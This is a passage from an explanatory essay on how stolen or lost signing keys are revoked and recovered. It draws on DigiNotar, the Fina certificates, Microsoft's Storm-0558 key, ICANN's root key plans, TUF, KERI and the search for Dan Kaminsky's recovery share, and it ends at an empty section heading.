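The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* instead examined how the government protected digital communication with citizens. According to a summary in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the June 2012 report found that senior officials were responsible for digital security but often unable to handle it, so the subject never came up at their meetings. The Board also thought that the government had relied too much on trust in DigiNotar and too little on regular audits. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* likewise describes the government as relying on the company's auditor.

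### What else follows for command credentials

The investigators were writing about certificates. The points in this part are inferences from their evidence, not their findings.

Keeping a key inside an HSM prevents an intruder from copying it, but not from using it. A burglar who has Ana's signing device for an evening can sign many orders and use them months later, after she has recovered the device and changed the lock. Anyone who recovers a key after an intrusion has to assume that such orders exist. ICANN keeps its HSMs offline and compares hashes, which makes such orders harder to obtain.

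Expiry dates limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. If ICANN's 21-day limit on signatures had applied to DigiNotar, the Google certificate of 10 July would have expired on 31 July, four days before the mass interception began. The attacker might have moved faster, but would have lost the use of the certificate once DigiNotar shut them out. However, shorter limits force honest holders to sign more often, and frequent signing is one reason DigiNotar's keys were always switched on.

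The record of what a key has signed should be kept where someone who controls the signing machine cannot alter it. DigiNotar kept its records on the signing machines, so the intruder who gained the ability to sign could also hide the signatures. Public logs now record website certificates for this reason. For orders to a machine, the verifier could log everything it accepted, but the log would reveal a forged order only after the machine had received it.

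DigiNotar also had reasons to stay silent and to believe that it had solved the problem, as the holder of any valuable key would. The warning came from Chrome, which had its own record of what to expect from Google and so did not rely on DigiNotar alone. A system that accepted any order with a valid signature, and had no other information about its commander, would have accepted a fraudulent order just as the other browsers accepted the fraudulent certificate.

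## How do systems learn that a key is no longer valid?

Suppose Ben loses his signing device on 4 May. Ana's certificate lets him command the dam until 30 June, so whoever finds the device can open the gates for the next 57 days. Signatures made with Ben's key will still pass verification after the key is cancelled, so the controller needs some other basis for rejecting them.

### Five ways to withdraw trust

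Expiry is the only method that needs no message. Ana wrote the end date into Ben's certificate, and the controller compares it with its own clock. Nobody can block this check, although someone who could turn back the clock could revive the certificate. Ana chose the date before anyone knew about the loss, so expiry may come too late.

Published revocation lists, like those DigiNotar's software signed, let an authority revoke a certificate after issuing it, but the revocation reaches verifiers only when they download the latest list. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for website certificates and requires authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain circumstances. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) states that revocation does not consistently happen on time. Even after an authority publishes a revocation, a verifier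 may keep using its old copy of the list for days.

Live status checks, like those DigiNotar's status server answered, use a protocol called OCSP. The answer can be more current than a revocation list, but the certificate authority learns which site the user is visiting, and the extra connection takes time.

Software makers can also collect revocations and push them to users' machines. Microsoft did so in September 2025, when the internet company Cloudflare complained that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued false certificates for a Cloudflare service. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Microsoft reported about nine hours later that it was blocking the certificates. Fina took about 18 hours to start revoking those still valid.

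Removing a trust anchor cancels everything certified under it, which is how browser makers dealt with DigiNotar. They can instead set a cutoff date, so that existing certificates work until they expire. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla did this with the authority Entrust, deciding to stop trusting certificates it issued after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. The owner of a root key can sometimes revoke it directly, as ICANN does when it signs a revocation with the old key signing key (KSK), but this only reaches verifiers that are online at the time.

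| Method | Who has to act | How long it takes | If an attacker blocks the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody, once the certificate exists | Until the end date | There is no message to block |
| Published list | The authority, then each verifier | Hours to days | The verifier has only its old list |
| Live status check | The authority | Until the authority updates its answers | The verifier gets no answer |
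| Pushed list | The software maker | Hours to days, plus the wait for each machine to update | The machine has only its old list |
| Removal of the anchor | The software maker or the machine's operator | Immediate by hand, longer through updates | The machine still trusts the anchor |

Machines that no longer get updates are a problem for both pushed lists and removal. An old chain of signatures for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was due to expire. Cloudflare warned that this would affect phones running Android 7.1.1 or older, because their lists of trusted authorities were out of date. Such a phone gradually loses access to honest websites and keeps trusting any authority that browser makers have since removed.

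### Accept or refuse when no answer comes

If a verifier checks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no reply, it can accept the certificate anyway (soft fail) or reject it (hard fail).

If a browser accepts a certificate when the status server doesn't answer, the check is useless against the attackers who matter most. To use a false certificate for Google, an attacker has to get between the user and Google, and from there can usually block the browser's request to the status server too. The browser then accepts the false certificate.

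If verifiers instead refuse certificates whose status they cannot check, an attacker who floods the status server, or an ordinary fault, can make every website that uses that authority unreachable. A CA/Browser Forum ballot notes that opening a single page can require dozens of status queries, and that timeouts become more frequent under various conditions. Suppose a page needs 30 queries and each fails independently one time in a thousand. A browser that refused on every failure would break about 3 per cent of page loads, almost all of them for honest sites. Browsers have therefore generally accepted certificates when the status check fails, and the ballot describes them giving up on queries that take too long.

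One compromise is to rely on a recent answer for a fixed time. Suppose the controller accepts Ben's certificate only while its latest revocation list is less than seven days old. A thief who cuts the line can then use Ben's key for at most seven days. Someone who wants to paralyse the dam must keep the line cut for up to seven days, which gives Ana time to drive there. The number of days sets the balance between the two risks, much as k does in a quorum.

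The choice also depends on the consequences of refusing. When a browser refuses, a page fails to load, but when the controller refuses during a flood, the gate stays shut. Ana could have the controller accept unchecked orders to close a gate and refuse unchecked orders to open one. That is safe only if closing a gate is harmless in every season, and a thief who knew the rule would know that the controller would accept orders to close.

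### Public logs and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

All of these methods except expiry depend on somebody noticing that a key or certificate is bad. Cloudflare describes the DigiNotar break-in as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works as follows:

1. An authority submits each website certificate to logs run by independent organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which normally travels with the certificate.
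3. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for their own names and complain about certificates they did not order.

The operator of a log regularly signs a single hash computed from all its entries. Anyone who saved an earlier hash can check that the operator has not removed or altered anything since. The log's timestamps also make it harder to backdate a certificate to avoid a cutoff like the one for Entrust.

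The logs cannot prevent a false certificate, and they help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without permission. Devices that use the resolver over an encrypted connection check its certificate, so anyone with a false certificate and its private key might have been able to impersonate the resolver. Fina put all 12 in the logs, where anyone could find them, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

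Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a service that warns customers about certificates they did not order. It lists three failures of its own. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters could not handle the number of legitimate certificates it obtains, and the resulting noise had kept it from turning on alerts for all its domains. It also misjudged two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, before a message to a public mailing list got its attention. It declared an incident more than two days after the first public report.

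In that message, Zhang (2025, *Incident Report*) pointed out that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within 33 minutes of issue, so somebody there presumably knew about them. The longest-lived remained valid for 102 days. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence of misuse.

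An attacker would have needed one of those private keys, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare says it was lucky that the false certificates were detected. Most programs that look up DNS names do not require certificates to be logged, so they would have accepted these even if Fina had kept them out of the logs.

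### Shorter lives

Because it is hard to tell verifiers about bad certificates, the industry has moved towards certificates that expire before anyone needs to revoke them. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 certificate authorities voted in favour, five authorities abstained, and nobody voted against. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule for the reductions, and Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, confirms that the first took effect on 15 March 2026.

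The last two columns below are calculated by assuming that a thief steals the key at a random moment in the certificate's life and that the owner renews as late as possible.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Average time left to a thief | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 4 |
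| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 8 |
| Optional six-day certificates | 6 days | 3 days | 61 |

The CA/Browser Forum ballot argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as domains change hands. It adds that status checks do not protect users adequately at the internet's present size, while verifiers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Shorter certificate lifetimes would also help the industry switch quickly if somebody found a weakness in a signature method. The ballot also cuts how long an authority may reuse proof that a customer controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

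The Forum had already created a category of short-lived certificates that authorities need not revoke. The maximum lifetime was initially 10 days and later 7. Let's Encrypt offers ones that last about six days, and it switched off its live status servers in August 2025. Chrome stopped making live checks for most certificates in 2012 and relies instead on a list that Google pushes to the browser.

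*Shorter certificates are coming*, by the security researcher Helme, reproduces a statement in which TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, explained why it abstained. TWCA agreed that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic, because nobody could show users how risky 100 days would be. It also feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. TWCA has a point, because the ballot includes no estimate of how much harm the last step would prevent. But the cuts are phased over three years partly so that the Forum can change course if problems appear.

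The Fina case roughly shows the effect of the new limit. All 12 certificates were valid for a year, and three were still valid on 3 September. Under a 47-day limit, one of those three would have expired in July and another on 3 September. The third was only eight days old and would still have worked.

Even with short-lived certificates, a verifier must either accept or refuse a certificate when it has no recent evidence that the certificate is valid. A verifier that rejects expired certificates has chosen to refuse, and the certificate's lifetime determines how recent the evidence must be. If a website with a six-day certificate renews it every three days, an attacker can take the site offline by keeping it from reaching its certificate authority for more than three days.

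### The key that Microsoft did not retire

Expiry dates and retirement plans protect people only if verifiers enforce them. When a user signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. The mail servers check the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can write a token for any user the key covers, without knowing the user's password.

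In May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email using tokens signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. This account comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that questioned Microsoft and 19 other organisations.

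Microsoft had intended to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but delayed because it had trouble strengthening the system for consumer accounts. It had automated key replacement for business accounts, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After that manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alerts to notify staff of the age of active keys. When the attacks began, 26 months after the key's planned retirement, Microsoft's servers were still accepting it.

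Operators can be tempted to delay replacing a key because a mistake cuts customers off immediately, while an old key left in place causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it. ICANN postponed a key change in 2017 for fear of an outage, but it kept working on the problem and completed the change a year later.

The old key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place in 2018. The code it gave developers checked that a signature was mathematically valid, but not that the key was authorized for that type of account. The mail system's developers assumed that it checked both. As a result, once they adopted the shared list in 2022, a consumer key could also give access to business and government mailboxes.

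The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the intruders could have used the key to open essentially any mailbox in the service, and they seem to have limited themselves to targets worth the risk of discovery.

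The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application read a mailbox. The rule had given false alarms before, but on 16 June staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence, so it could not examine the earlier activity after Microsoft told it about the intrusion.

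Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into devices. It did not discover until 26 June that tokens it had never issued carried a valid signature from the 2016 key. Microsoft owned both the key and the servers that checked it, so it did not have to wait for anyone else to install an update. The Board dates the key's invalidation to 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered the forgery, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the key in its web mail service on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and imposed a further block on 3 July. On either account, Microsoft took longer to find out that the key was stolen than to stop its servers accepting it.

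After the shutdown, only the intruders could have been using the key, which helped Microsoft trace them. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the first forged token would have failed, and anyone watching for attempts to use retired keys could have discovered the theft.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. According to Microsoft, a signing system crashed in April 2021, the dump contained the key, and staff moved the dump to a less protected network, where the group later broke into an engineer's account. But Microsoft had found no dump containing the key, and it told the Board in November that its account was inaccurate. It did not correct the public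 version until March 2024. Microsoft still thinks the key most likely left the secure system through some operational error, but it has no logs to prove this.

The Board calls a theft by unknown means far more serious than one with a known cause, because the owner cannot tell whether the weakness remains. Microsoft therefore could not be sure that moving to a new key would be enough. It has since put its signing keys in HSMs and automated their replacement. Microsoft says in *Securing our future* (2025) that these steps address the routes it "suspect[s]" the group used.

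The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and limiting each key to one customer where possible. It wants providers to keep access logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. It also points to Google, which relies as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token would be missing from the database even if its signature were valid. The Board notes that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider to sign their users in. For the dam, Ana could list each order on a separate machine, and the controller could check the list before opening a gate. Someone who stole only her key could not then command the controller. But the controller would be making a live check again, and Ana would have to decide what it should do when the other machine did not respond.

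## Can the rightful holders regain control after a key is stolen?

Suppose a thief copies Ana's key on 4 May and she notices on 9 May. She generates a new key pair and sends the controller a message signed with the old key: "Somebody has stolen my key. From now on, accept only this new one." The thief sends the same message with a different public key, and both signatures are valid because both were made with the old key.

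The controller could act on whichever message arrives first, but the thief knew about the theft five days before Ana did. If it acts on the latest message, control switches every time one of them sends another. If it ignores both, the thief can keep using the old key to open gates. Ana could add personal details to her message, but the controller can check a detail only if it already has a record of it, and then the detail is a second secret.

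A verifier can use only what it has stored and what it receives, so if two people can send it exactly the same messages, any rule that lets one of them replace the key lets the other do so too. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats an attacker who can get any file signed as if they had the key, because a system that installs updates cannot tell the two situations apart. The rightful holder can recover control only if they differ from the thief in some way that the verifier could already recognise before the theft, such as by having a second key that the thief lacks.

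The controller can safely obey one order from either the rightful holders or the thief, which is to stop accepting the stolen key. A thief who sends that order only shuts themselves out. But the controller then has no valid key, and somebody still has to give it a new one.

Samuel and colleagues describe two cases from August 2008 in which this difference was missing. Intruders broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. The signing key was on the server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed in, so the intruders might have captured both. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, and the intruders could have sent out their own replacement the same way if they had the old key. Around the same time, an intruder got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat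 believed its hardware had kept the key safe, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the packages.

### What RFC 5011 does about a stolen root key

In an ordinary rollover, ICANN uses the old key to introduce the new one, and a thief who has the old key can do the same. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (RFC 5011, StJohns 2007) therefore requires resolvers to wait 30 days before accepting a new key but to act at once on a revocation, which only the revoked key itself can sign.

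A thief with a copy of the KSK could immediately certify a false zone signing key and forge answers for names under the root, at least for resolvers whose traffic they could intercept. The wait does not prevent this, but it makes it harder for the thief to gain permanent control. Once a resolver has accepted a key, it must keep accepting it until it receives a revocation signed with that same key. If the thief got a key of their own onto a resolver's list, it would still work even if ICANN revoked all its own keys.

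To get a resolver to accept their own key, the thief has to keep genuine key lists away from it for the whole 30 days. If the resolver sees one validly signed list without the thief's key, it drops the key and the wait starts again. A copy of the root's list is good for 48 hours, and StJohns's formula requires the resolver to refresh it by the halfway point, so the thief would have to replace about 30 daily lists in a row. StJohns admits that a determined attacker could do this to a single resolver.

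The same rule can also work against ICANN. Suppose a resolver accepts only the stolen key while ICANN is introducing a replacement. The thief can sign a list of keys that omits the replacement, and if they get it to the resolver once a month, the 30-day wait never ends. Revoking the stolen key early would not help ICANN, because a resolver abandons a candidate key when all the keys that vouched for it have been revoked. The resolver would then have no trust anchor for the root, and under RFC 5011 it would stop checking signatures, as if nobody had ever configured one. The thief could cause the same result by revoking the key. For the DNS, this is a return to the years before the root had signatures, but a sluice controller that stopped checking signatures would open its gates for anyone.

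StJohns's remedy is a standby key, whose private half can stay locked in a safe or split among several people until the owner needs it. If a thief copies the active key A, the owner publishes a list that marks A as revoked and adds a new key C, signing the list with both A and the standby key B. Resolvers drop A at once, rely on B, and accept C 30 days later. The thief cannot revoke B without B's private key.

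The rule that a key must sign its own revocation protects B, but it can also help a thief. If a burglar takes the only copy of A, the owner can still sign with B but cannot revoke A. Leaving A off the list doesn't help, because resolvers keep accepting a missing key until they see its revocation. PTI has copies of the KSK at two sites, so it could probably still sign the revocation after a burglary at one of them.

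According to StJohns, owners can recover as long as thieves have not obtained every accepted key, so an owner with three keys can lose two. If all the keys are compromised, someone has to update every resolver by hand or by another route that does not depend on those keys.

KSK-2024 was in effect a standby key until October 2026, although PTI kept it at the same two sites as KSK-2017. After ICANN revokes KSK-2017 in January 2027, up-to-date resolvers will accept only KSK-2024 until they can accept KSK-2027, at the end of May at the earliest. There will therefore be no standby key for at least four and a half months.

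### ICANN's emergency plan

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) distinguishes compromise, where PTI can no longer keep the private key secret, from loss, where PTI can no longer use it. The plan lists theft of equipment from a key facility under both, because a thief may obtain the key and leave PTI without it.

After a suspected theft:

1. PTI's security staff report to the committee of PTI and ICANN representatives that writes the rules for the KSK. The committee decides whether to replace the key and how soon.
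2. PTI informs the public within 48 hours. If it cannot hold a ceremony soon enough, it generates an interim trust anchor "using the best available means" and publishes it within the same 48 hours.
3. Resolver operators get at least 30 days' notice to install the new anchor.
4. Verisign may then publish a key list signed only with the new key. PTI must revoke the old one, provided it still has a copy to sign the revocation with.
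5. PTI holds a ceremony within 90 days to generate the new official KSK. If circumstances allow, the interim key introduces it through RFC 5011.

The 30-day notice period is a compromise between the risk that the stolen key is misused and the risk of an outage. Operators need time to install the new anchor, but resolvers must keep accepting the stolen key in the meantime because the genuine list still depends on it. Thirty days is also how long a thief needs to get a false anchor onto a resolver they have isolated, and the thief may have started long before PTI discovered the theft.

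A companion document, PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), gives the practical steps. If the Crypto Officers cannot come in time, staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. If neither facility is usable, staff film themselves generating a temporary KSK in an HSM somewhere else. Once a facility and enough officers are available, PTI replaces the temporary key in a proper ceremony. PTI can therefore act without the Crypto Officers, who are volunteers, and outsiders would have to rely on its recordings and signed statements when deciding whether to trust the temporary key.

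The emergency plan requires revocation after a theft. But for a theft where a facility is still usable, the procedure calls for staff to destroy the existing KSK "if possible" before generating a new one, and does not mention signing a revocation first. Staff who followed the list literally could therefore destroy the key needed to sign its revocation. They would have to prepare the revocation first.

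If PTI lost the key, it would discover the loss at the latest when it needed the key for a ceremony, and Verisign would then have signatures for at least 33 more days. If PTI could not rebuild the key from its backup, making a new one might take 48 hours and the notice period would take 30 days, which would leave one day to spare.

Nobody can revoke a lost key or use it to introduce a successor, so automatic updates under RFC 5011 no longer work and resolver operators have to install the new anchor by hand. This would be hard. Even in the planned change to KSK-2024, when most resolvers could update themselves, nearly 5 per cent of those sending signals still did not report the new key after 18 months. ICANN has never had to use its emergency plan, so nobody knows how many operators would act within 30 days.

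### Separate roles and two quorums

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) for programs that download and install software updates. It grew out of the updater for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The targets role signs the list of genuine files.
- The release role, now called the snapshot role, signs a list of the current versions of the other lists, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
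- The timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement of which release list is the latest.
- The root role signs a file that names the keys for every role, including its own.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a server needs constant access to it. A thief with only that key can hide new updates from a machine for a while but cannot get it to install anything. Installing malicious software requires the timestamp, release and targets keys together, or a quorum of root keys. The root keys can stay offline because the holders seldom need them.

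Suppose a software company has three root keys, any two of which can sign, and an intruder steals the keys for the three other roles. The intruder can now send malicious updates to any customer whose connection they can intercept. Two root holders fetch their keys and sign a new root file that names new keys for those roles. Customers' machines install the new root file and reject everything the intruder signs afterwards. The intruder might have raised the version numbers so high that the company's real files look out of date. To fix this, the current specification of The Update Framework requires machines to delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root file changes the keys for those roles.

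If the thief instead takes one of the three root keys, the other two holders can replace it. Each root file has a version number, and a machine accepts version 6 only if a quorum of the keys in version 5 and a quorum of those in version 6 have both signed it. If version 5 requires two signatures and version 6 requires three, the file needs two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. A holder whose key is in both versions counts towards both. The old quorum authorises the change, and the new one presumably guards against a mistake by proving that somebody has the new keys and can sign with them. Unlike in RFC 5011, the remaining holders can remove a stolen key without a copy of it.

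TUF fails if the thief obtains two of the three root keys. The thief can then sign their own version 6, naming only their own keys. A machine that accepts it will reject the company's version 6, because the next version must be 7, and will accept a version 7 only if the thief's keys sign it. Machines that got the company's version 6 first are safe, so the company and the thief are racing each other, as Ana and her thief were.

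Recovery can also fail when the thief controls a machine's connection and blocks the new root file. The machine then keeps trusting the stolen keys until its old root file expires. Samuel and colleagues recommend a long life for this file, even several years for some projects, partly because each signing session exposes the root keys to theft.

Retired root keys remain dangerous too. A machine that has been switched off for years catches up by downloading each root file in turn, and it ignores the expiry dates of the intermediate ones. A thief who collects a quorum of the version 1 keys could therefore mislead any machine still on version 1, even after that file has expired. The company should destroy retired root keys, as PTI does with old KSKs.

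Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys will tend to store them together, where they give no more protection than a single key. Losing root keys is also serious. Foundries.io, which manages software for connected devices, tells customers in *Offline Factory TUF Keys* never to lose the file containing their root keys. Without it they cannot change any of their TUF keys, and once the root file expires they cannot send updates to their devices.

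### Committing to a hidden next key

Pre-rotation uses one extra key to distinguish the owner from a thief. It comes from KERI, a system for proving control of an online identifier, which Smith (2019) set out in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*.

Suppose Ana generates two key pairs when she sets up the dam. The controller stores her first public key and a digest of the second. She keeps the second private key in a safe, unused until she needs to change keys. The first entry in a KERI log likewise contains the current public key and a digest of the next one, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. To change keys, Ana sends a message containing the second public key and a digest of a third, signed with the second private key. The controller hashes the second public key, compares the result with the stored digest and checks the signature. The Foundation's *Next Key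 Configuration Commitment* states the general rule that the keys named in the earlier commitment must sign the change.

The thief copies Ana's first key on 4 May. They can open and close gates, but they cannot install a key of their own because its digest will not match the stored one. WebOfTrust's *pre rotation* explains that, in a system without this protection, a thief can take full control by changing the key. On 9 May Ana opens the safe and sends her change message. The controller accepts it because the sender has the second key, without needing to know who the sender is, and the thief's copy of the first key stops working.

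Ana's hidden key has two advantages over a standby key in RFC 5011. It can retire the current key without using that key, so she could recover even if a burglar had taken the only copy of the first key. Its public half also stays secret until she uses it, whereas an RFC 5011 standby key has to be public before resolvers can accept it. Someone with a quantum computer that could derive private keys from public ones could break Ana's first key but would have only a digest of the second. The current KERI standard, Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026), includes a section on recovering from a surprise quantum attack.

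Pre-rotation does not help if the thief has both keys, for example from copying them during setup. WebOfTrust notes that the method assumes the private keys are still secret when the owner creates the identifier. A thief with both keys can reveal the second key first and commit to a third key of their own. Ana could sign a conflicting change, and anyone who saw both changes could prove that the same keys had signed incompatible messages. Smith (2023), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, presents such proofs as an advantage over public certificate logs, which reveal an inconsistency but don't prove that it was deliberate. But the proof does not show which signer is the rightful owner.

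Losing the second key is just as serious, because nobody could then replace the first key, and a thief who had the first key could command the dam for as long as the controller relied on it. Keeping spare copies of the second key makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Ana also has to generate the third key during the emergency, so a thief who still has access to her computer may get that one too.

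Finally, recovery applies to future orders. Under KERI, a key change can supersede ordinary entries that the thief added to the identifier's log, but Ana cannot bring back water that has already gone through the gate.

| What has happened | RFC 5011 with a standby key | The Update Framework | Hidden next key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the everyday key | The owner revokes it and uses the standby | A root quorum names a new key | The next key replaces it |
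| A thief takes the only copy of it | The standby works, but nobody else can revoke the stolen key | A root quorum names a new key | The next key replaces it |
| A thief also has the standby, a root quorum or the next key | Recovery out-of-band | Recovery out-of-band | Recovery out-of-band |
| A thief copies the everyday key and the owner has lost the reserve | Owner and thief can both introduce new keys | Recovery out-of-band | Recovery out-of-band |

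### When only an outsider can decide

Once a thief has everything the verifier checks, someone has to reach the verifier by another route. Samuel and colleagues say that holders cannot reliably replace compromised root keys without a trusted communication channel. The current TUF specification also recommends an out-of-band update but warns that recovering safely is "nearly impossible". By then the attackers may have installed malware that might make a machine ignore the new key or falsely report accepting it. Its owner may have to replace the software or the whole machine.

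An out-of-band recovery essentially repeats the original installation. The manufacturer wrote Ana's first key into the controller, and software makers ship TUF's first root file with their programs. Whoever could do that the first time can usually do it again, so they are able to decide who regains control, but this does not establish that they are entitled to.

For the dam, ownership would determine who is entitled to control. The owners could send an engineer to write a new key into the controller's memory, and if two people both claimed to own the dam, a court could examine the deeds. But this method is only as secure as the lock on the controller's cabinet and the guard who checks the engineer's papers, because an impostor with a forged letter could install a new key without having the old one.

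Authority over the DNS root key is divided. PTI runs the KSK under a contract with ICANN, and their joint committee can decide to replace the key, but StJohns writes that accepting a key is "wholly the decision of the resolver owner". If two groups each claimed to be ICANN's legitimate management and published rival anchors, each operator would have to choose between them, perhaps by looking at court rulings, ICANN's usual channels, or statements from Crypto Officers they knew. This would be slow and might split the internet for a while, but it would be hard to abuse, because an impostor would have to convince thousands of independent operators.

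Outsiders could step in at DigiNotar without any of its keys because the browser makers controlled their own trust lists and the Dutch government had a power of attorney from the board.

Smith objects to relying on outsiders at all. In the 2019 design he describes someone whose identifier depends on an administrator as "merely a renter", who needs the administrator's continuing permission and is exposed to its mistakes. Anyone who can restore Ana's control can also take it away, and might do so if bribed or ordered to by a court. KERI therefore works without such an administrator. But if a thief gets both of Ana's keys, nobody within the system has the authority to return her identifier, so she has to abandon it and persuade everyone who relied on it to accept another.

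## What happens when key holders die or lose their shares?

If Ana dies in an accident and nobody else can use her key, her family might open her safe, the dam's owners might have a sealed copy, or the manufacturer might send an engineer to install a new key. Any of these would restore control, but would also have worked without her consent while she was alive. Whoever designs a key system has to decide how easy it should be to restore control when a holder is missing, because the same method can override a holder who refuses.

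### The Recovery Key Share Holders

PTI keeps encrypted backups of the KSK in the same safes as its HSMs. It has split the key that decrypts them among seven ICANN volunteers, called Recovery Key Share Holders, who have almost nothing to do outside a disaster. If every HSM broke down or lost its contents, PTI would call the share holders in, rebuild the decryption key from their shares and load the KSK into a working device. Neither PTI's staff nor the share holders can recover the KSK from the backup alone, because the staff lack the shares and the share holders lack access to the safes.

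Kim Davies, who runs IANA, said at ICANN's 2021 workshop that his staff had little contact with the share holders. Crypto Officers come to ceremonies, where staff try to test all their smartcards, which reveals faulty ones. The original share holders attended the first ceremony in Culpeper in 2010 and had not been back since. Staff expect them to keep their shares in a secure place, such as a bank deposit box, and ask them once a year to attest that the shares are safe. Under its current policy, IANA asks for proof of possession at this yearly inventory, but a holder can prove possession of a sealed bag even if the smartcard inside no longer works.

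### Finding Dan Kaminsky's share

One of the seven was Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher who had found a serious flaw in the DNS in 2008. Davies credits Kaminsky's discoveries with helping to make the case for signing the root. When Kaminsky died in April 2021, Davies's staff had no emergency contact for him and had not thought much about what to do when a share holder was permanently unavailable.

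After Kaminsky died, ICANN's staff waited a few weeks, then found members of his extended family through press interviews. The relatives sent them to his attorney, whose job included telling genuine callers from impostors. The staff had to explain who they were and why they wanted the secret he had held, as a thief would also have had to do. They eventually reached his parents, who knew about the role because he had told them and were keen to help.

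Kaminsky's parents did not know where his share was because he had kept the location secret from everyone, as ICANN had asked. A search of his home and belongings did not find it. He had been living in San Francisco, but the family and the staff decided that the share was probably in a deposit box in New York. They did not know which bank or branch. Probate, the legal process of settling his estate, took many months. Even after they had identified the likely branch, the estate could not get access immediately.

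His family eventually flew to New York just to have the box drilled open, and found the share inside. Davies met them in San Francisco the next day and took the share to Los Angeles the day after that. His team locked it, still in its tamper-evident bag from 2010, in a secure facility at ICANN's office there.

Davies hoped to appoint a successor in early 2022. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022), the handover took place in Culpeper on 12 May, more than a year after Kaminsky's death. The new holder was David Lawrence, another American.

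Someone at the workshop asked why the staff had gone to so much trouble when the other six shares were enough for a recovery. Davies replied that the alternative was to make a new set of shares, which would have required all seven holders to meet in one place, and the pandemic ruled that out. He thought that without the pandemic they might have given up the search after a month or two and recalled everyone.

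### Four shares or five

Davies told the workshop that Kaminsky's death had left a quorum of "four of six", but he most likely misremembered, and the number was five throughout. The 2025 editions of ICANN's practice statement and IANA's policy both require five shares for a recovery. The policy's change log, which goes back to October 2018, lists no change to the threshold between 2021 and 2025, although staff rewrote the recovery section in March 2024 to cover the new Thales HSMs. Davies was also answering a question live, about a detail he had cut from his slides.

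Recovery could have gone ahead with two of the six remaining holders absent if it needed four shares, but with only one absent if it needed five. If it needed five and each holder is absent 10 per cent of the time, as in the earlier tables, Kaminsky's death raised the chance of a blocked recovery from 2.6 per cent to about 11 per cent. Travel restrictions at the time made absence much more likely than 10 per cent.

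IANA's policy also draws a puzzling line between two recovery procedures. One applies when two to four shares are permanently lost, and the other when more than four are. But recovery requires five of the seven shares, so the third loss already makes the remaining shares useless. The first procedure therefore covers both the loss of two shares, which is harmless, and the loss of three or four, which makes recovery impossible. The line would make sense for the Crypto Officers, three of whom are enough to activate an HSM.

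### What Davies wanted to change

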